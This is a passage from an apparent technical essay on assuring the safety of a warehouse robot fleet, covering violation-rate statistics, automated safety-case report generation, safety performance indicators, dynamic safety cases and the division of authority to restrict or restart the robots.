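where *V* means that the robot violates R1 in an encounter. The log helps only with *P*(*V*). At the permitted rate, and with the earlier guess that 1 violation in 1,000 injures someone, the first term is 1 in 10 million encounters. The second term covers people hurt by a robot that kept to R1, such as somebody who steps out from behind a shelf. If that happened in just 1 in a million encounters, it would cause ten times as many injuries as the violations, and eliminating every violation would reduce injuries by only about 9%.

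Counting injuries directly is not practical either. If nobody was hurt in 120,000 encounters, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 40,000 on the probability of injury per encounter. To support a bound of 1 in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million encounters without an injury, which would take a million operating hours, or almost six years with all twenty robots running non-stop.

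Developers of self-driving cars are also tempted to use a frequent event in place of a rare one, and often publish how many times a human driver had to take over. Zhao and colleagues argue that this count does not measure safety. Drivers sometimes take over without need, and sometimes miss a danger that passes without consequences. As the cars improve, drivers may also pay less attention and take over less often when they should. A company judged by this count has an incentive to reduce takeovers, whether or not that makes the cars safer. Even a falling count does not guarantee that the cars are getting safer, because the latest software update may have made them less safe in a way that will not appear in the record until the next failure.

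The warehouse developer could reduce the violation rate by making the robots move past people at 0.29 m/s, or by letting them brake later and harder, just before the half-second mark. The verifier would record "satisfied" for both, although moving slowly might well reduce injuries and braking late would probably increase them.

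## Generating the report from the log

Once the developer has settled the claims, the verifier and the statistics, a program can do most of the work of turning the log into a report. Every night it can count verdicts, calculate bounds, fill in the argument and print the pages. It can't determine whether the argument makes sense, so people have to judge that and record their judgements in a form the program can read.

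### The procedure

Besides the log, the program reads five files, and each should have a named person responsible for it:

- The *pattern* holds the claims, with blanks for names and numbers, and the reasoning steps that connect them.
- The *bindings* fill the blanks. They tie each claim to a requirement, a verifier version, a software version and, where it has one, a statistic with a limit.
- The *counting rules* fix the period, the confidence level and the treatment of inconclusive verdicts.
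- The *judgements* list the reasoning steps and outside evidence, such as a camera audit, that people have accepted or rejected.
- The *defeaters* list every doubt that anyone has raised, marked as open, answered or upheld.

```
load the five files and the log
stop if the bindings name a different version of the pattern
stop if the counting rules differ from the copy lodged before the log began
stop if the log does not match the outside checkpoint

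for each record in the log:
    if its hash, signature or replay fails:    put it in DOUBTFUL
    else if its versions differ from bindings: put it in OTHER VERSIONS
    else if its verdict is inconclusive:       put it in DOUBTFUL
    else:                                      put it in DECIDED
remove from DOUBTFUL any record that an accepted judgement has settled,
    and count it as that judgement directs

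for each claim, from the bottom of the argument to the top:
    results = empty list
    if the claim has a statistic:
        best  = bound if all doubtful and missing encounters were satisfied
        worst = bound if all of them were violations
        if worst <= limit:     add SUPPORTED
        else if best > limit:  add NOT SUPPORTED
        else:                  add UNDECIDED
    if the claim needs outside evidence:
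        add the judgement on it, or UNDECIDED if there is none
    if the claim has child claims:
        add the status of every child
        add the judgement on the reasoning step, or UNDECIDED if none
    for each defeater of the claim:
        if upheld: add NOT SUPPORTED;  if open: add UNDECIDED
    if results is still empty: add UNDECIDED
    status = NOT SUPPORTED if any result is NOT SUPPORTED,
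             else UNDECIDED if any result is UNDECIDED,
             else SUPPORTED
    attach all counter-evidence, whatever the status

print the report, marked DRAFT
remove the mark when the named people have signed this exact file
```

"Undecided" means the argument could still succeed if the missing evidence or judgement is favourable. "Not supported" means the argument has failed as it stands, so somebody has to change the argument, change the robots or collect a new log. Neither status means the claim is false.

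The bindings prevent a good log for one policy from supporting a claim about another policy. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar link for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. Each monitored claim has a monitor identifier that links it to the monitor's log. After a violation, the claim would be labelled "Reopened", with the relevant log entry attached.

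A binding can be technically correct and still attach a result to the wrong claim. One property in the same paper is described as meaning that warning-level radiation always triggers the robot's Caution mode, but its formula requires only that the robot be in Caution mode at some point while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that ignored nine warnings and reacted to the tenth would satisfy the formula. If a generator attached this result to the English description, the argument would look complete even though the result doesn't support the description.

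No program can rule this out, but it can at least require evidence that somebody has checked. Basir, Denney and Fischer did this for spacecraft navigation software in *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code* (2011). Their tool generated the core of the argument from proofs about the code and read everything else from a "certification file". If an engineer stated that a signal in the design corresponded to a variable in the code, the file also recorded who had inspected that correspondence, and the inspection became evidence in the safety case. The warehouse bindings need similar entries, such as one recording who checked that *d* in the formula for R1 is the distance to the nearest person.

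### Records that fail the checks

The program counts records that fail their integrity check as doubtful, together with the inconclusive ones. If it deleted them instead, someone could hide a violation by damaging its record. In the warehouse log, the bound stays within the limit for up to three more violations, so four damaged records would be enough to leave the claim unsupported.

Records from other software versions don't count towards the claim, but the report should state how many there are and why they exist. Many such records may mean that somebody changed the policy partway through a period of poor results.

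The program also has to detect when there are no data at all. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024), which applies an engineering method of the same name to an underwater vehicle, includes a check that can miss this. Every 50 milliseconds, the check tests whether the latest obstacle reading lies within plausible ranges. If it doesn't, the part of the assurance case that relies on the sensor becomes invalid. But before the vehicle has supplied any data, the stored reading consists of zeros, which lie within all six ranges, so the rule as published would pass with no sensor connected. The rule doesn't check the reading's time stamp, which is initially set to −1. In the warehouse, the program can detect missing data by looking for gaps in the status records that the verifier writes every minute.

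Under the ACCESS rule, a single out-of-range reading invalidates part of the underwater vehicle's case, but a single violation of R1 is compatible with a limit of 1 in 10,000. For claims about rates, the generator therefore needs the statistic from the bindings and can't just pass each verdict upward.

### Why supported children are not enough

Suppose the warehouse developer had split G1 into only two claims, that the verdicts in the log are correct and that the log covers every encounter. Suppose both were true and the program had marked them as supported. If a parent's status depended only on its children, the program would mark G1 as supported too, even though the 597 inconclusive encounters could contain violations. The program could not tell from the status of the two claims that another claim was missing.

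The procedure therefore requires a separate judgement on each reasoning step. A person decides whether the parent claim must be true if all its children are, and signs the answer. The signature should cover the exact wording of the parent and its children, including any limits. If someone later edits a claim, the signature no longer matches and the step goes back to undecided. New counts from the log don't affect the signature, so the reviewer doesn't have to sign again every night.

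With the Evidential Tool Bus, a program that runs other assurance tools and collects their results, whoever writes the rules makes this judgement. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024), Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues used it for a car that parks itself. They wrote the argument pattern in Datalog, a language for logical rules. Under the top rule, the parking system is safe if the requirements are valid, each component is safe and the system as a whole is safe. The program works down from this rule, runs a tool wherever a claim needs evidence, and returns either a complete set of claims or the step that failed. Sorokin and colleagues note that a person has to write and validate the rules, which is manageable while they are simple.

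The example also shows how a claim at the bottom of an argument can be accepted without checking the test results. It uses OpenSBT, a tool that searches a simulation for situations in which the car behaves dangerously and outputs the failing tests. In the published code, the program runs OpenSBT, stores the failing tests as evidence and then adds the claim about testing to its database, without checking how many tests failed. It would therefore add the claim even if OpenSBT found a hundred near-collisions. That is acceptable if the claim is only that somebody tested the car, but the rule above it uses this claim, with two others, to conclude that the whole system is safe. Each binding in the warehouse therefore needs a pass criterion as well as a tool.

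Failure is much easier to pass up through a safety case than success. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) presents a machine-readable version of the GSN standard. As in the standard, when an element is not valid, the elements that depend on it automatically become not valid, but a valid element has no automatic effect on them. In the warehouse, one failed assumption about the aisle layout would be enough to invalidate G8, and with it G1, G3 and G0. Confirming that assumption would remove only one reason to doubt them.

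OntoGSN stores the argument as a database, so an engineer can query it for lowest-level claims that have no evidence, or for evidence more than 180 days old. It doesn't check whether the text in each element makes sense, so an argument can be well formed and still be nonsense.

### Counter-evidence and sign-off

The program should attach counter-evidence to every claim, including those it marks as supported, because a reader who sees only supporting evidence can't tell whether anyone looked for evidence against the claim. For G1, the counter-evidence includes the violations, any satisfied verdicts with a margin smaller than the sensor error, the doubtful records and any incident reports that mention the robots' speed.

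People then read the draft and sign it. They should be able to lower a claim's status by adding a defeater. To raise it, they should have to add evidence or change the argument, because both leave a trace. Otherwise, a manager could bypass the procedure by replacing "undecided" with "supported".

The program gives the same result for the same files, so the customer can run its own copy and compare the results. Lee and colleagues propose a similar separation for AI systems in general, in which developers use one program to build a safety case, outside assessors use another to check it, and a registry holds the approved versions.

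### What the published tools have shown

Each of these tools covers part of the procedure:

| Method | What it automates | What the demonstration covered | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basir and colleagues' generator | Builds the core argument from proofs about code | One spacecraft navigation subsystem | People supplied the requirements, assumptions and inspections |
| Evidential Tool Bus | Runs tools, requires every sub-claim, repeats only the affected parts after a change | Automated valet parking, with one testing tool connected | The tools needed for a complete case |
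| ACCESS | Re-evaluates parts of the case as new data arrive | A range check on one sensor of an underwater vehicle, with simulated data | Claims about the vehicle's behaviour during operation |
| OntoGSN | Spreads "not valid" and finds gaps in an argument | An example about a language model's resistance to attacks | Any connection to a robot |
| Continuous assurance framework | Rebuilds the argument when model-checking results change | A model of a nuclear inspection robot | The whole runtime phase |

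As designed, the continuous assurance framework comes closest to the warehouse procedure, but Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only part of it, a plug-in that watches the file of formal properties. When an engineer saves a change to the file, the plug-in runs the model checker PRISM, extracts the results and writes a new argument with one claim for each property. An engineer then adds the monitor identifiers by hand. In the warehouse procedure, these identifiers belong in the bindings, because otherwise the developer would have to add them again to every new version of the argument. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave the monitors, and the link from monitor results back to the claims, to future work.

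The framework would also give some claims a numerical confidence score and reopen any whose score fell below a threshold, such as 0.95. Like other confidence figures, these scores would be easy to overinterpret.

ENTRUST, by Calinescu and colleagues, also combines verification before deployment with verification during operation. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, it is meant for systems that may change their own configuration. It is therefore more relevant to a robot that switches controllers by itself than to the warehouse fleet, whose policy stays fixed while evidence accumulates.

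Only Wei and colleagues, of those in the table, report how much time a tool saves. Three engineers each developed the same two subsystems, one with ordinary documents, one with general modelling software and one with the ACCESS tool. For a navigation unit, they needed 1,143, 502 and 105 minutes respectively. Because only one person used each method, some of the difference may come from the engineers themselves. Wei and colleagues also didn't compare the quality of the arguments.

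For the other subsystem, a power supply, checking the design documents and evaluating the case took 380 minutes by hand and 4 minutes with the tool. The first step, which includes the hazard analysis, took 45 minutes by hand and 40 with the tool, though the engineer with the tool also set up a modelling language in that time. This suggests that automation saves a lot of time on checking but little on thinking about what could go wrong.

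None of these demonstrations starts with the log of a real robot and ends with a finished report, and none includes a learned policy that steers a robot. NASA's Troupe project had monitors on a real rover but didn't add their results to the assurance case. Yan and colleagues' method updates the assurance case automatically, but from checks on models.

Even so, somebody may have connected all the parts. *A Case Study of Continuous Assurance Argument for Level 4 Automated Driving* (Kodama, Matsuno and colleagues, 2024) addresses a closely related problem, and a company could easily have a complete but unpublished system. A developer who adopts the procedure should still treat the connections between the parts as new software and test them. For example, they could run the generator on logs with known faults, such as a deleted day or a violation relabelled as satisfied, and check that the status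 changes as it should.

### What a language model may write

A safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents, according to *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024). A language model could draft that much text in minutes, and researchers have tested language models on safety cases since at least *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023).

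Sivakumar first gave GPT-4 a 19-question quiz on the GSN standard. She then asked it to write safety cases for three systems that already had published ones, including a lane management system for cars, and compared the results with the originals. The generated cases had "moderate accuracy" and were close in meaning to the originals. She warns that the model can invent facts and give different answers to the same question.

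A model could do well on both tests without being able to build a correct safety argument. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) objects to such quizzes because the answers are in manuals that anyone can find online. A model may have learned those answers in training. Comparison with a published safety case has a similar weakness if the model was trained on that case. Semantic similarity can also miss serious errors. "At most 1 in 10,000 encounters" and "at most 1 in 1,000 encounters" are worded almost identically, but the second allows ten times as many violations.

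Later studies give the model more to work with. *Automatic instantiation of assurance cases from patterns using large language models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2025) uses models to fill in existing argument patterns, so people supply the structure. *Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments* (Zambou Zambou, 2025) adapts a small model, Llama-3-8B, to draft GSN arguments from a system description and completed safety analyses. *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo: Are We There Yet?* (Odu, Boaye Belle and Wang) moves on to a full self-driving platform. To answer yes to the question in that title, someone would have to check each claim in a generated case against evidence from Apollo itself, as well as whether the case reads like one written by an expert.

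GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable, so "moderate accuracy" probably understates what they can do, though these studies don't show by how much. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiments with current models and unpublished safety cases, preferably including some with deliberate mistakes.

But the main reasons for limiting a model's role would hold even if the model were accurate. A calculation should give the same answer every time, and an ordinary program already does the counting well. A better model would also write a more convincing case for an unsafe fleet. And the people who accept a risk must be able to explain why, which they can't do if they only approved a text that sounded right.

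A reasonable division for the warehouse report would be:

| Part of the report | Language model's role | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the argument in ordinary prose | Writes a draft | A person compares it with the claims |
| Descriptions of violations | Writes a draft from the stored readings | The program inserts the numbers, and a person checks the rest |
| Hazards and defeaters | Suggests additions | A person decides on each one, and the report keeps the rejected ones |
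| New argument patterns | Suggests a structure | A person accepts every reasoning step |
| Counts, bounds, versions and dates | None | The program calculates or copies them |
| Status of a claim | None | The program applies the fixed rules |
| Accepted risks and sign-off | None | Named people decide |

A model is probably most useful for suggesting hazards and defeaters, because a reviewer can reject a bad suggestion in a minute and a good one might reveal a hazard that everyone had missed. The list may still be incomplete when the model stops producing new suggestions.

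When a model drafts the report's prose, a program can check that every number and document reference exists in the source files, which catches invented test reports. The check would miss a sentence like "the three violations were minor", which contains no wrong number but could be badly misleading if one robot passed a worker at 0.9 m/s. A draft can also leave out the inconclusive encounters without stating anything false. The report should therefore print the counts in fixed fields that the model can't edit, and mark which paragraphs the model drafted.

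### The page for the warehouse claim

The program would print the page below for G1 after the camera audit. The developer has lowered the allowance in G7 from 9 hidden violations to 3 but has not yet replaced G6. The warehouse, dates, version numbers and record numbers are all invented.

| Claim G1 | The robots violate R1 in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters with a person |
|---|---|
| **Status** | **NOT SUPPORTED** |
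| Effect on other claims | G3 and G0 are not supported either |
| Period | 5 April to 7 May 2027, 4,000 operating hours, 20 robots |
| Versions | Policy 2.1, safety controller 1.3, verifier 1.0, argument pattern 1.2 |
| Verdicts | 119,400 satisfied, 3 violated, 597 inconclusive |
| Records that failed integrity checks | 0 |
| Limit | 0.01% |
| Upper bound if no doubtful or missing encounter was a violation | 0.0065% (95% confidence) |
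| Upper bound if all of them were violations | About 1.4% (at least 90% confidence) |
| Counter-evidence | Violations in records 18204, 61977 and 104530; 10 encounters on camera but not in the log |
| Open defeater | Encounters in the same shift may not be independent, which would raise both bounds |

| Basis for the status | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Undecided | The limit lies between the two bounds |
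| G5: the verifier is right | Undecided | No test with staged violations on file for verifier 1.0 |
| G6: the log is complete | Not supported | The camera audit found 10 of 2,000 encounters missing; the true share could be 0.85% |
| G7: at most 3 inconclusive encounters hid a violation | Undecided | Nobody has reviewed the footage of the 597 encounters |
| G8: future encounters will be no worse | Undecided | No tests in other conditions on file |
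| Reasoning step from G5–G8 and the statistic to G1 | Accepted | Independent reviewer, 7 June 2027, for pattern 1.2 |

| Written by people | |
|---|---|
| Developer's response | We will find out why the sensors missed people, fix the cause and collect a new log. Reviewing the footage of the inconclusive encounters would not be enough, because G6 would still be false. |
| Sign-off | Independent reviewer: signed 14 June 2027. Accepting manager: not yet signed. This page is a DRAFT. |

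The first bound is below the limit, so a generator that counted only the recorded violations would have printed "supported" for the same log. The status is "not supported" because of G6. The evidence against G6 came from the audit, in which people spent days measuring distances in camera footage. Without the audit, G6 would have had no accepted evidence, and the program would have marked both G6 and G1 as undecided.

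## Keeping the safety case current during operation

The developer's fix for the missed people will probably change the sensor software, so the new log will describe a different system from the old one. Other changes will be harder to notice. Staff get used to the robots, shelves move and floors wear down, and any of these can make a claim false that was true when somebody signed it.

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the dynamic safety case, which its owners keep revising with data from operation. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney contrasts this with the common perception that people get a safety case approved and then forget about it.

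Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* describes keeping a safety case current as a cycle. Engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor data relevant to those points, analyse whether the data cross a threshold, and respond by changing the system or the argument. Software can apply some responses automatically. One example rule removes a branch of the argument when an assumption behind it, such as a limit on traffic density, turns out to be false. Another creates an urgent task for an engineer when confidence in a branch drops too low.

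If the aisles move, the warehouse generator should keep G8 and mark it "not supported" rather than delete it. Deleting G8 would leave one fewer claim beneath G1, which might make G1 look better supported than before.

Most companies are far from doing this. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* says that standards require revisions but give little guidance on making them, and that one change can force many others, which are hard to find in badly structured documents. According to a literature review by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, companies still maintained safety cases by hand, which was error-prone and very expensive. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) says that practical applications of dynamic safety cases are still rare.

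### Choosing indicators for R1

Safety performance indicators connect the safety case to operation. A lagging indicator counts harm or failures that have already happened, such as injuries. A leading indicator warns of them beforehand, for example by counting unexpected emergency stops. Lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600, according to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*.

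The share of encounters that violate R1 is a leading indicator for injuries, and its threshold is 1 in 10,000. The developer still has to choose a time window. During the period of the log, the fleet had about 3,600 encounters a day, or 25,000 a week. The table compares a fleet that violates R1 at the recorded rate of 1 in 40,000 with one at 1 in 5,000, twice the limit, assuming independent encounters:

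| Window | Encounters | Violations that breach the threshold | Chance of a breach at 1 in 40,000 | Chance of a breach at 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 3,600 | 1 | 9% | 51% |
| One week | 25,000 | 3 | 2.6% | 88% |
| 33 days | 120,000 | 13 | Under 0.01% | 99.5% |

With a daily window, a good fleet would set off a false alarm about every 12 days, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. The 33-day window almost never gives a wrong result, but a bad fleet would commit about 24 violations before the developer got the result. A week seems a reasonable compromise, with a false alarm about once every nine months. Checking the last seven days every night would detect problems sooner but raise more false alarms.

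A breached threshold should reopen G1 for investigation, but it does not prove G1 false. Ratiu and colleagues explain that under UL 4600, a breach means that the claim is violated. This is too strong for a claim about a rate, because a fleet exactly at the permitted rate would have three or more violations in 46% of weeks. The claim can also be false while the indicator stays within its threshold.

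A second indicator could count inconclusive verdicts, of which there were about 124 a week. If encounters were independent, a threshold of 160 would cause a false alarm about once in a thousand weeks. If the average count rose by 50%, the threshold would catch the increase in about 98% of weeks. Encounters cluster, so the developer should measure how much the weekly count varies before setting the threshold.

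Neither indicator covers encounters missing from the log, so G6 needs its own, such as the share found missing in a monthly camera audit.

Ratiu and colleagues also propose "meta-SPIs", which check whether the other indicators work. One detects accidents that happened without warning from the lower-level indicators. If a robot knocked someone over in a week when every warehouse indicator was within its threshold, the developer would have to look for a missing indicator as well as the cause of the accident. Another detects a repeat breach before anyone has finished analysing the last one, which suggests that the safety team can't keep up.

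The response should match the increase in risk. Ratiu and colleagues give examples ranging from lowering the speed, through shrinking the operating area, to grounding the fleet. For R1, a convenient interim response is to have the conventional safety controller cap every robot at 0.3 m/s throughout the warehouse while the developer finds out why the sensors miss people. As long as the controller works, the robots then can't break R1 even if their sensors miss everybody. They would take more than three times as long to cross an open stretch, so the operator would have a strong incentive to get the problem fixed.

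### Tying indicators to a risk model

A breached threshold does not show how much more likely an accident has become. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, address this by linking each indicator to an event or a barrier (a measure meant to stop one event from leading to a worse one) in a risk model.

The example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers it along the centreline of the runway. The accident to avoid is the aircraft running off the side of the runway. One barrier, called perception failover, should disengage the network when it can't detect the runway markings.

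The example uses invented figures:

1. In 32 flight tests before deployment, the barrier fails 8 times. The estimated probability that it works is therefore 24/32, or 0.75.
2. Denney and Pai add one standard deviation to this estimate, which gives 0.825, or about 8 successes in 10. The indicator becomes "at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations".
3. To get aircraft off the runway sooner, the operator lets the network stay engaged for longer when the position is wrong. The barrier now fails 4 times in 10 operations.
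4. A Bayesian update adds the new results to the old ones. The estimate falls to (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or 0.714.
5. The estimated probability of obscured markings rises from 0.05 to 0.067. With both changes, the risk model raises the probability of leaving the runway from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000.

The risk ratio, Denney and Pai's term for the new probability divided by the old one, is 1.49. The accident stays in the same "low" risk category, so a reader who looked only at categories would miss the increase. The operator then also lets the emergency brakes engage later. No aircraft has left the runway, but the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the original and above the acceptable level.

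Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin practical drift. Each relaxation improves performance and seems harmless because nothing goes wrong. To detect the drift, the developer must keep counting failures against the original requirement, even after the operator relaxes the barrier.

In the example, a barrier that still worked exactly 75% of the time would breach the indicator in 47% of ten-operation windows, so a breach is weak evidence of deterioration. The update also appears to count the same ten operations inconsistently. It treats six of them as successful uses of the barrier, but assumes that the markings were obscured, and the barrier therefore needed, only four times. Either the barrier was needed more than four times or it failed all four times, and correcting for either would raise the risk ratio above 1.49.

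Updating thresholds can also make drift harder to see. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, suggest setting the threshold at the estimated probability of an event times the number of missions. If the count exceeds the threshold, they recalculate both the probability and the threshold from all the data. Suppose the warehouse developer started from 12 violations in 120,000 encounters, which gives a weekly threshold of 2.5. After a week with 10 violations, the threshold would rise to 3.8, so a fleet that kept getting worse would face a higher threshold each time. Denney and colleagues guard against this by comparing the resulting risk with a fixed target and stopping operation if the risk is too high. For R1, the developer should likewise keep the limit at 1 in 10,000 whatever the log contains.

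A risk model can also show that an indicator matters less than it seems. In the warehouse, for example, robots that comply with R1 may cause most injuries, and the indicator for R1 would not change if those injuries became more common.

### Consistency between the indicators and the argument

As people add indicators to a dashboard and claims to an argument, the two can become inconsistent. Denney and Pai therefore want a formal definition of consistency. They first require the argument to follow the risk model, working backwards from each accident to its causes. At every step, the argument includes claims that the barriers work and that each cause is as rare as assumed in the model. The indicators then monitor those claims.

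Their definition uses two operations. *F* extracts the indicators from an argument, and *G* builds a skeleton argument from a set of indicators. Applying *G* and then *F* must return exactly the indicators the developer started with. Applying *F* and then *G* to an argument must return a skeleton that the original argument refines, so the original may contain more reasoning than the skeleton but not less. In practice, every indicator should have a reason in the argument, and everything measurable in the argument should have an indicator.

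The warehouse argument fails this test because G4 depends on the guess that 1 violation in 1,000 injures someone, and no indicator monitors that guess. The developer could start by counting how many violations end in contact between a robot and a person. At about three violations a month, the count would take years to give a useful estimate, so the crash tests would remain the main evidence.

Denney and Pai have so far only outlined this definition, and it doesn't yet cover changes such as replacing a barrier. Their tool AdvoCATE can import live data, calculate the indicators and link them to claims. The implementation is preliminary and still passes single estimates through the risk model without their uncertainty.

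### A method that penalises violations at once

When a system has a long good record, an ordinary Bayesian update barely lowers confidence after a new violation. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a faster-reacting method from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. Herd and Heinemann tested it in a driving simulator on a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks.

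Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, they are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W} \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W} \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

*W* controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence arrives, and is usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false. In tests before deployment, the network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. Adding *W* = 2 to these counts gives a denominator of 2,442, so belief is 0.956, disbelief 0.043 and uncertainty 0.001. This uncertainty depends only on the number of cones, so Herd and Heinemann add more to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data.

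During operation, the SPI checks windows of ten camera frames. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The same formulas turn each window into an opinion. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 10/12, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 2/12. If one frame is a violation, belief falls to 9/12 and disbelief rises to 1/12.

The method then updates the opinion about the claim, *ω<sub>c</sub>*, with the opinion from the window, *ω<sub>SPI</sub>*:

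$$\omega_c' = \neg\omega_{SPI} \boxtimes (\omega_c \oplus \omega_{SPI})$$

The operation ⊕ adds the new evidence to the old, as a Bayesian update would. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so disbelief in the SPI becomes a challenge to the claim. The operation ⊠ applies the challenge by moving some of the claim's belief to disbelief, leaving uncertainty unchanged. A clean window contains no disbelief, so there is no penalty and confidence rises slowly.

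If a window contains one violation, an ordinary Bayesian update from the cone figures would lower the expected success rate from 0.9562 to 0.9560. Herd and Heinemann say only that their penalty is proportional to the challenge. If the penalty moved exactly 1/12 of the belief, belief would drop from 0.956 to about 0.876, and recovery would take about 440 clean windows.

To react this quickly, Herd and Heinemann's method does not follow Bayes' theorem exactly. They accept this because a violation can require prompt action, whereas a short period without violations is only weak evidence of safety. But the result is no longer a probability that can be used in a risk calculation. A violation counts twice, once as new evidence and once as a penalty, and a recent violation lowers the result more than an old one, whereas the order of the evidence does not affect an ordinary Bayesian update.

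The cone example has other problems that would matter in a warehouse:

- A frame with no cones in it counts as a success, so driving along an empty road increases confidence in cone detection. The warehouse log avoids this because it counts only encounters.
- A network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never trigger a violation, and belief would keep rising.
- The monitor has to know how many cones are really there. A simulator supplies this information, but a real car or robot would need a second source, like the ceiling cameras.
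- The length of the window determines the penalty. One violation among ten observations gives a disbelief of 1/12, but one among 1,000 gives about 1/1,000.
- A violation doesn't always lower belief. If a claim starts with one favourable observation and no others, a window with nine clean frames and one violation would raise belief from 0.33 to about 0.71 under the same assumption about the penalty.

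Herd and Heinemann also assume that the windows are independent, and leave correlation between them to future work. For the warehouse, the score could alert somebody to check the fleet, but the status of G1 should still come from the upper bound on the violation rate, because that bound has a clear meaning.

### What should reopen a claim

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) gives a systematic way to choose the events that reopen a claim. Before deployment, engineers ask what could happen in operation to defeat each element of the argument. For each possibility, they decide what to monitor, how to judge it and what value triggers a review.

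In the self-driving car example, one trigger is a rate of missed pedestrians 10% above the rate in the tests. The car would still meet its safety requirement at that rate, so engineers have time to investigate. Other triggers are modified hardware, camera images unlike those in the tests, an unapproved software version, and more than six months since the last camera calibration. Engineers can detect many of these with only a maintenance record or a version check.

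A similar analysis of the warehouse could produce this table. The claims above the reopened ones also lose their support automatically.

| Event | Claims to reopen | Immediate automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Three violations of R1 in a week | G1 | Cap all robots at 0.3 m/s and attach the records to the claim |
| A jump in inconclusive verdicts | G6 and G7 | Create an urgent task to inspect the sensors |
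| Approved update to the policy or the robots' sensor software | G1, G2, G4 and G8; G5 to G7 if the verifier uses the same sensors | Start a separate count for the new version |
| Unapproved software version on a robot | All claims, for that robot | Bring the robot to a safe stop |
| New site or changed layout | G2, G4 and G6 to G8 | Keep the robots out of the new area |
| Changed verifier | G5 to G7, and G1 | Replay the stored readings through the new version |
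| Injury without any earlier warning | G2 and G4 | Cap all robots at 0.3 m/s and preserve the records |

After a policy update, the old log may still be used as evidence, but only if the developer explicitly argues that the new policy is no worse. The developer also has to review the indicators. For instance, a policy that takes quieter routes would have fewer encounters, so a weekly window would contain less evidence than before.

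A new site can undermine claims that rest on evidence outside the log. Workers at another warehouse may kneel more often, or the floor may be slippery enough to lengthen the braking distance. The developer therefore has to repeat the hazard analysis and brake tests as well as collect new encounters.

A change to the verifier is easy to overlook because the robots behave exactly as before. A better sensor might detect encounters that the old one missed, which could suddenly raise the number of recorded violations. A less sensitive sensor would make the fleet look safer. Replaying old logs can show the effect of new checking code but not of a new sensor, because the logs contain only the old sensor's readings. The developer should run the old and new verifiers side by side for a few weeks and compare their records with camera footage.

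### Who may restore a claim or stop the fleet

Software should be able to reopen claims and restrict the robots by itself, but only people should restore a claim or lift a restriction. Doing either by mistake could injure someone, whereas an unnecessary restriction only delays work in the warehouse.

Automatic changes also need a rule for how one failure affects the rest of the argument. Denney, Menzies and Pai colour each claim red, orange or green, and offer two rules for turning a parent claim red. The strict rule turns the parent red if any child is red, while the permissive rule doesn't if any child is green. Under the permissive rule, evidence that the verifier is right (G5) could hide the failure of the claim that the log is complete (G6). The warehouse's safety case needs the strict rule because G1 depends on both claims.

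A confidence score recovering by itself should not be a reason to restore anything either. Under Herd and Heinemann's method, enough clean windows would eventually raise belief again even if nobody had found the cause of the violation. They suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts a minimum time, to keep the system from switching back and forth. But waiting delays the reaction the penalty was meant to speed up. For the speed cap, it would be better to act on the breach immediately and wait before lifting the cap.

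Hawkins and Ryan Conmy say that after a trigger, people should first assess which parts of the safety case are affected, which may go well beyond the claim attached to the trigger. They should then either document a rebuttal or take action. A rebuttal might be that another sensor still detects the pedestrians whom the camera misses. If they restrict the system while they look for a solution, they should state the restriction at the top of the safety case. In the warehouse, G0 would temporarily read "The fleet is acceptably safe around people in this warehouse at speeds up to 0.3 m/s", supported by evidence that the controller enforces the cap.

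For the warehouse, the powers could be divided as follows:

| Decision | Who may take it |
|---|---|
| Stop a robot or the whole fleet | Anyone working in the warehouse, or the safety controller |
| Cap the speed or close an area | The monitoring software, the shift supervisor or the developer |
| Reopen a claim | The monitoring software, or anyone with a documented doubt |
| Restore a claim | The independent reviewer, after new evidence or a documented rebuttal |
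| Lift a cap or restart a stopped fleet | The accepting manager, with the reviewer's written agreement |

Nobody should have to prove that the fleet is unsafe before stopping it, because a worker who sees a robot speed past a colleague can't wait for the weekly count.

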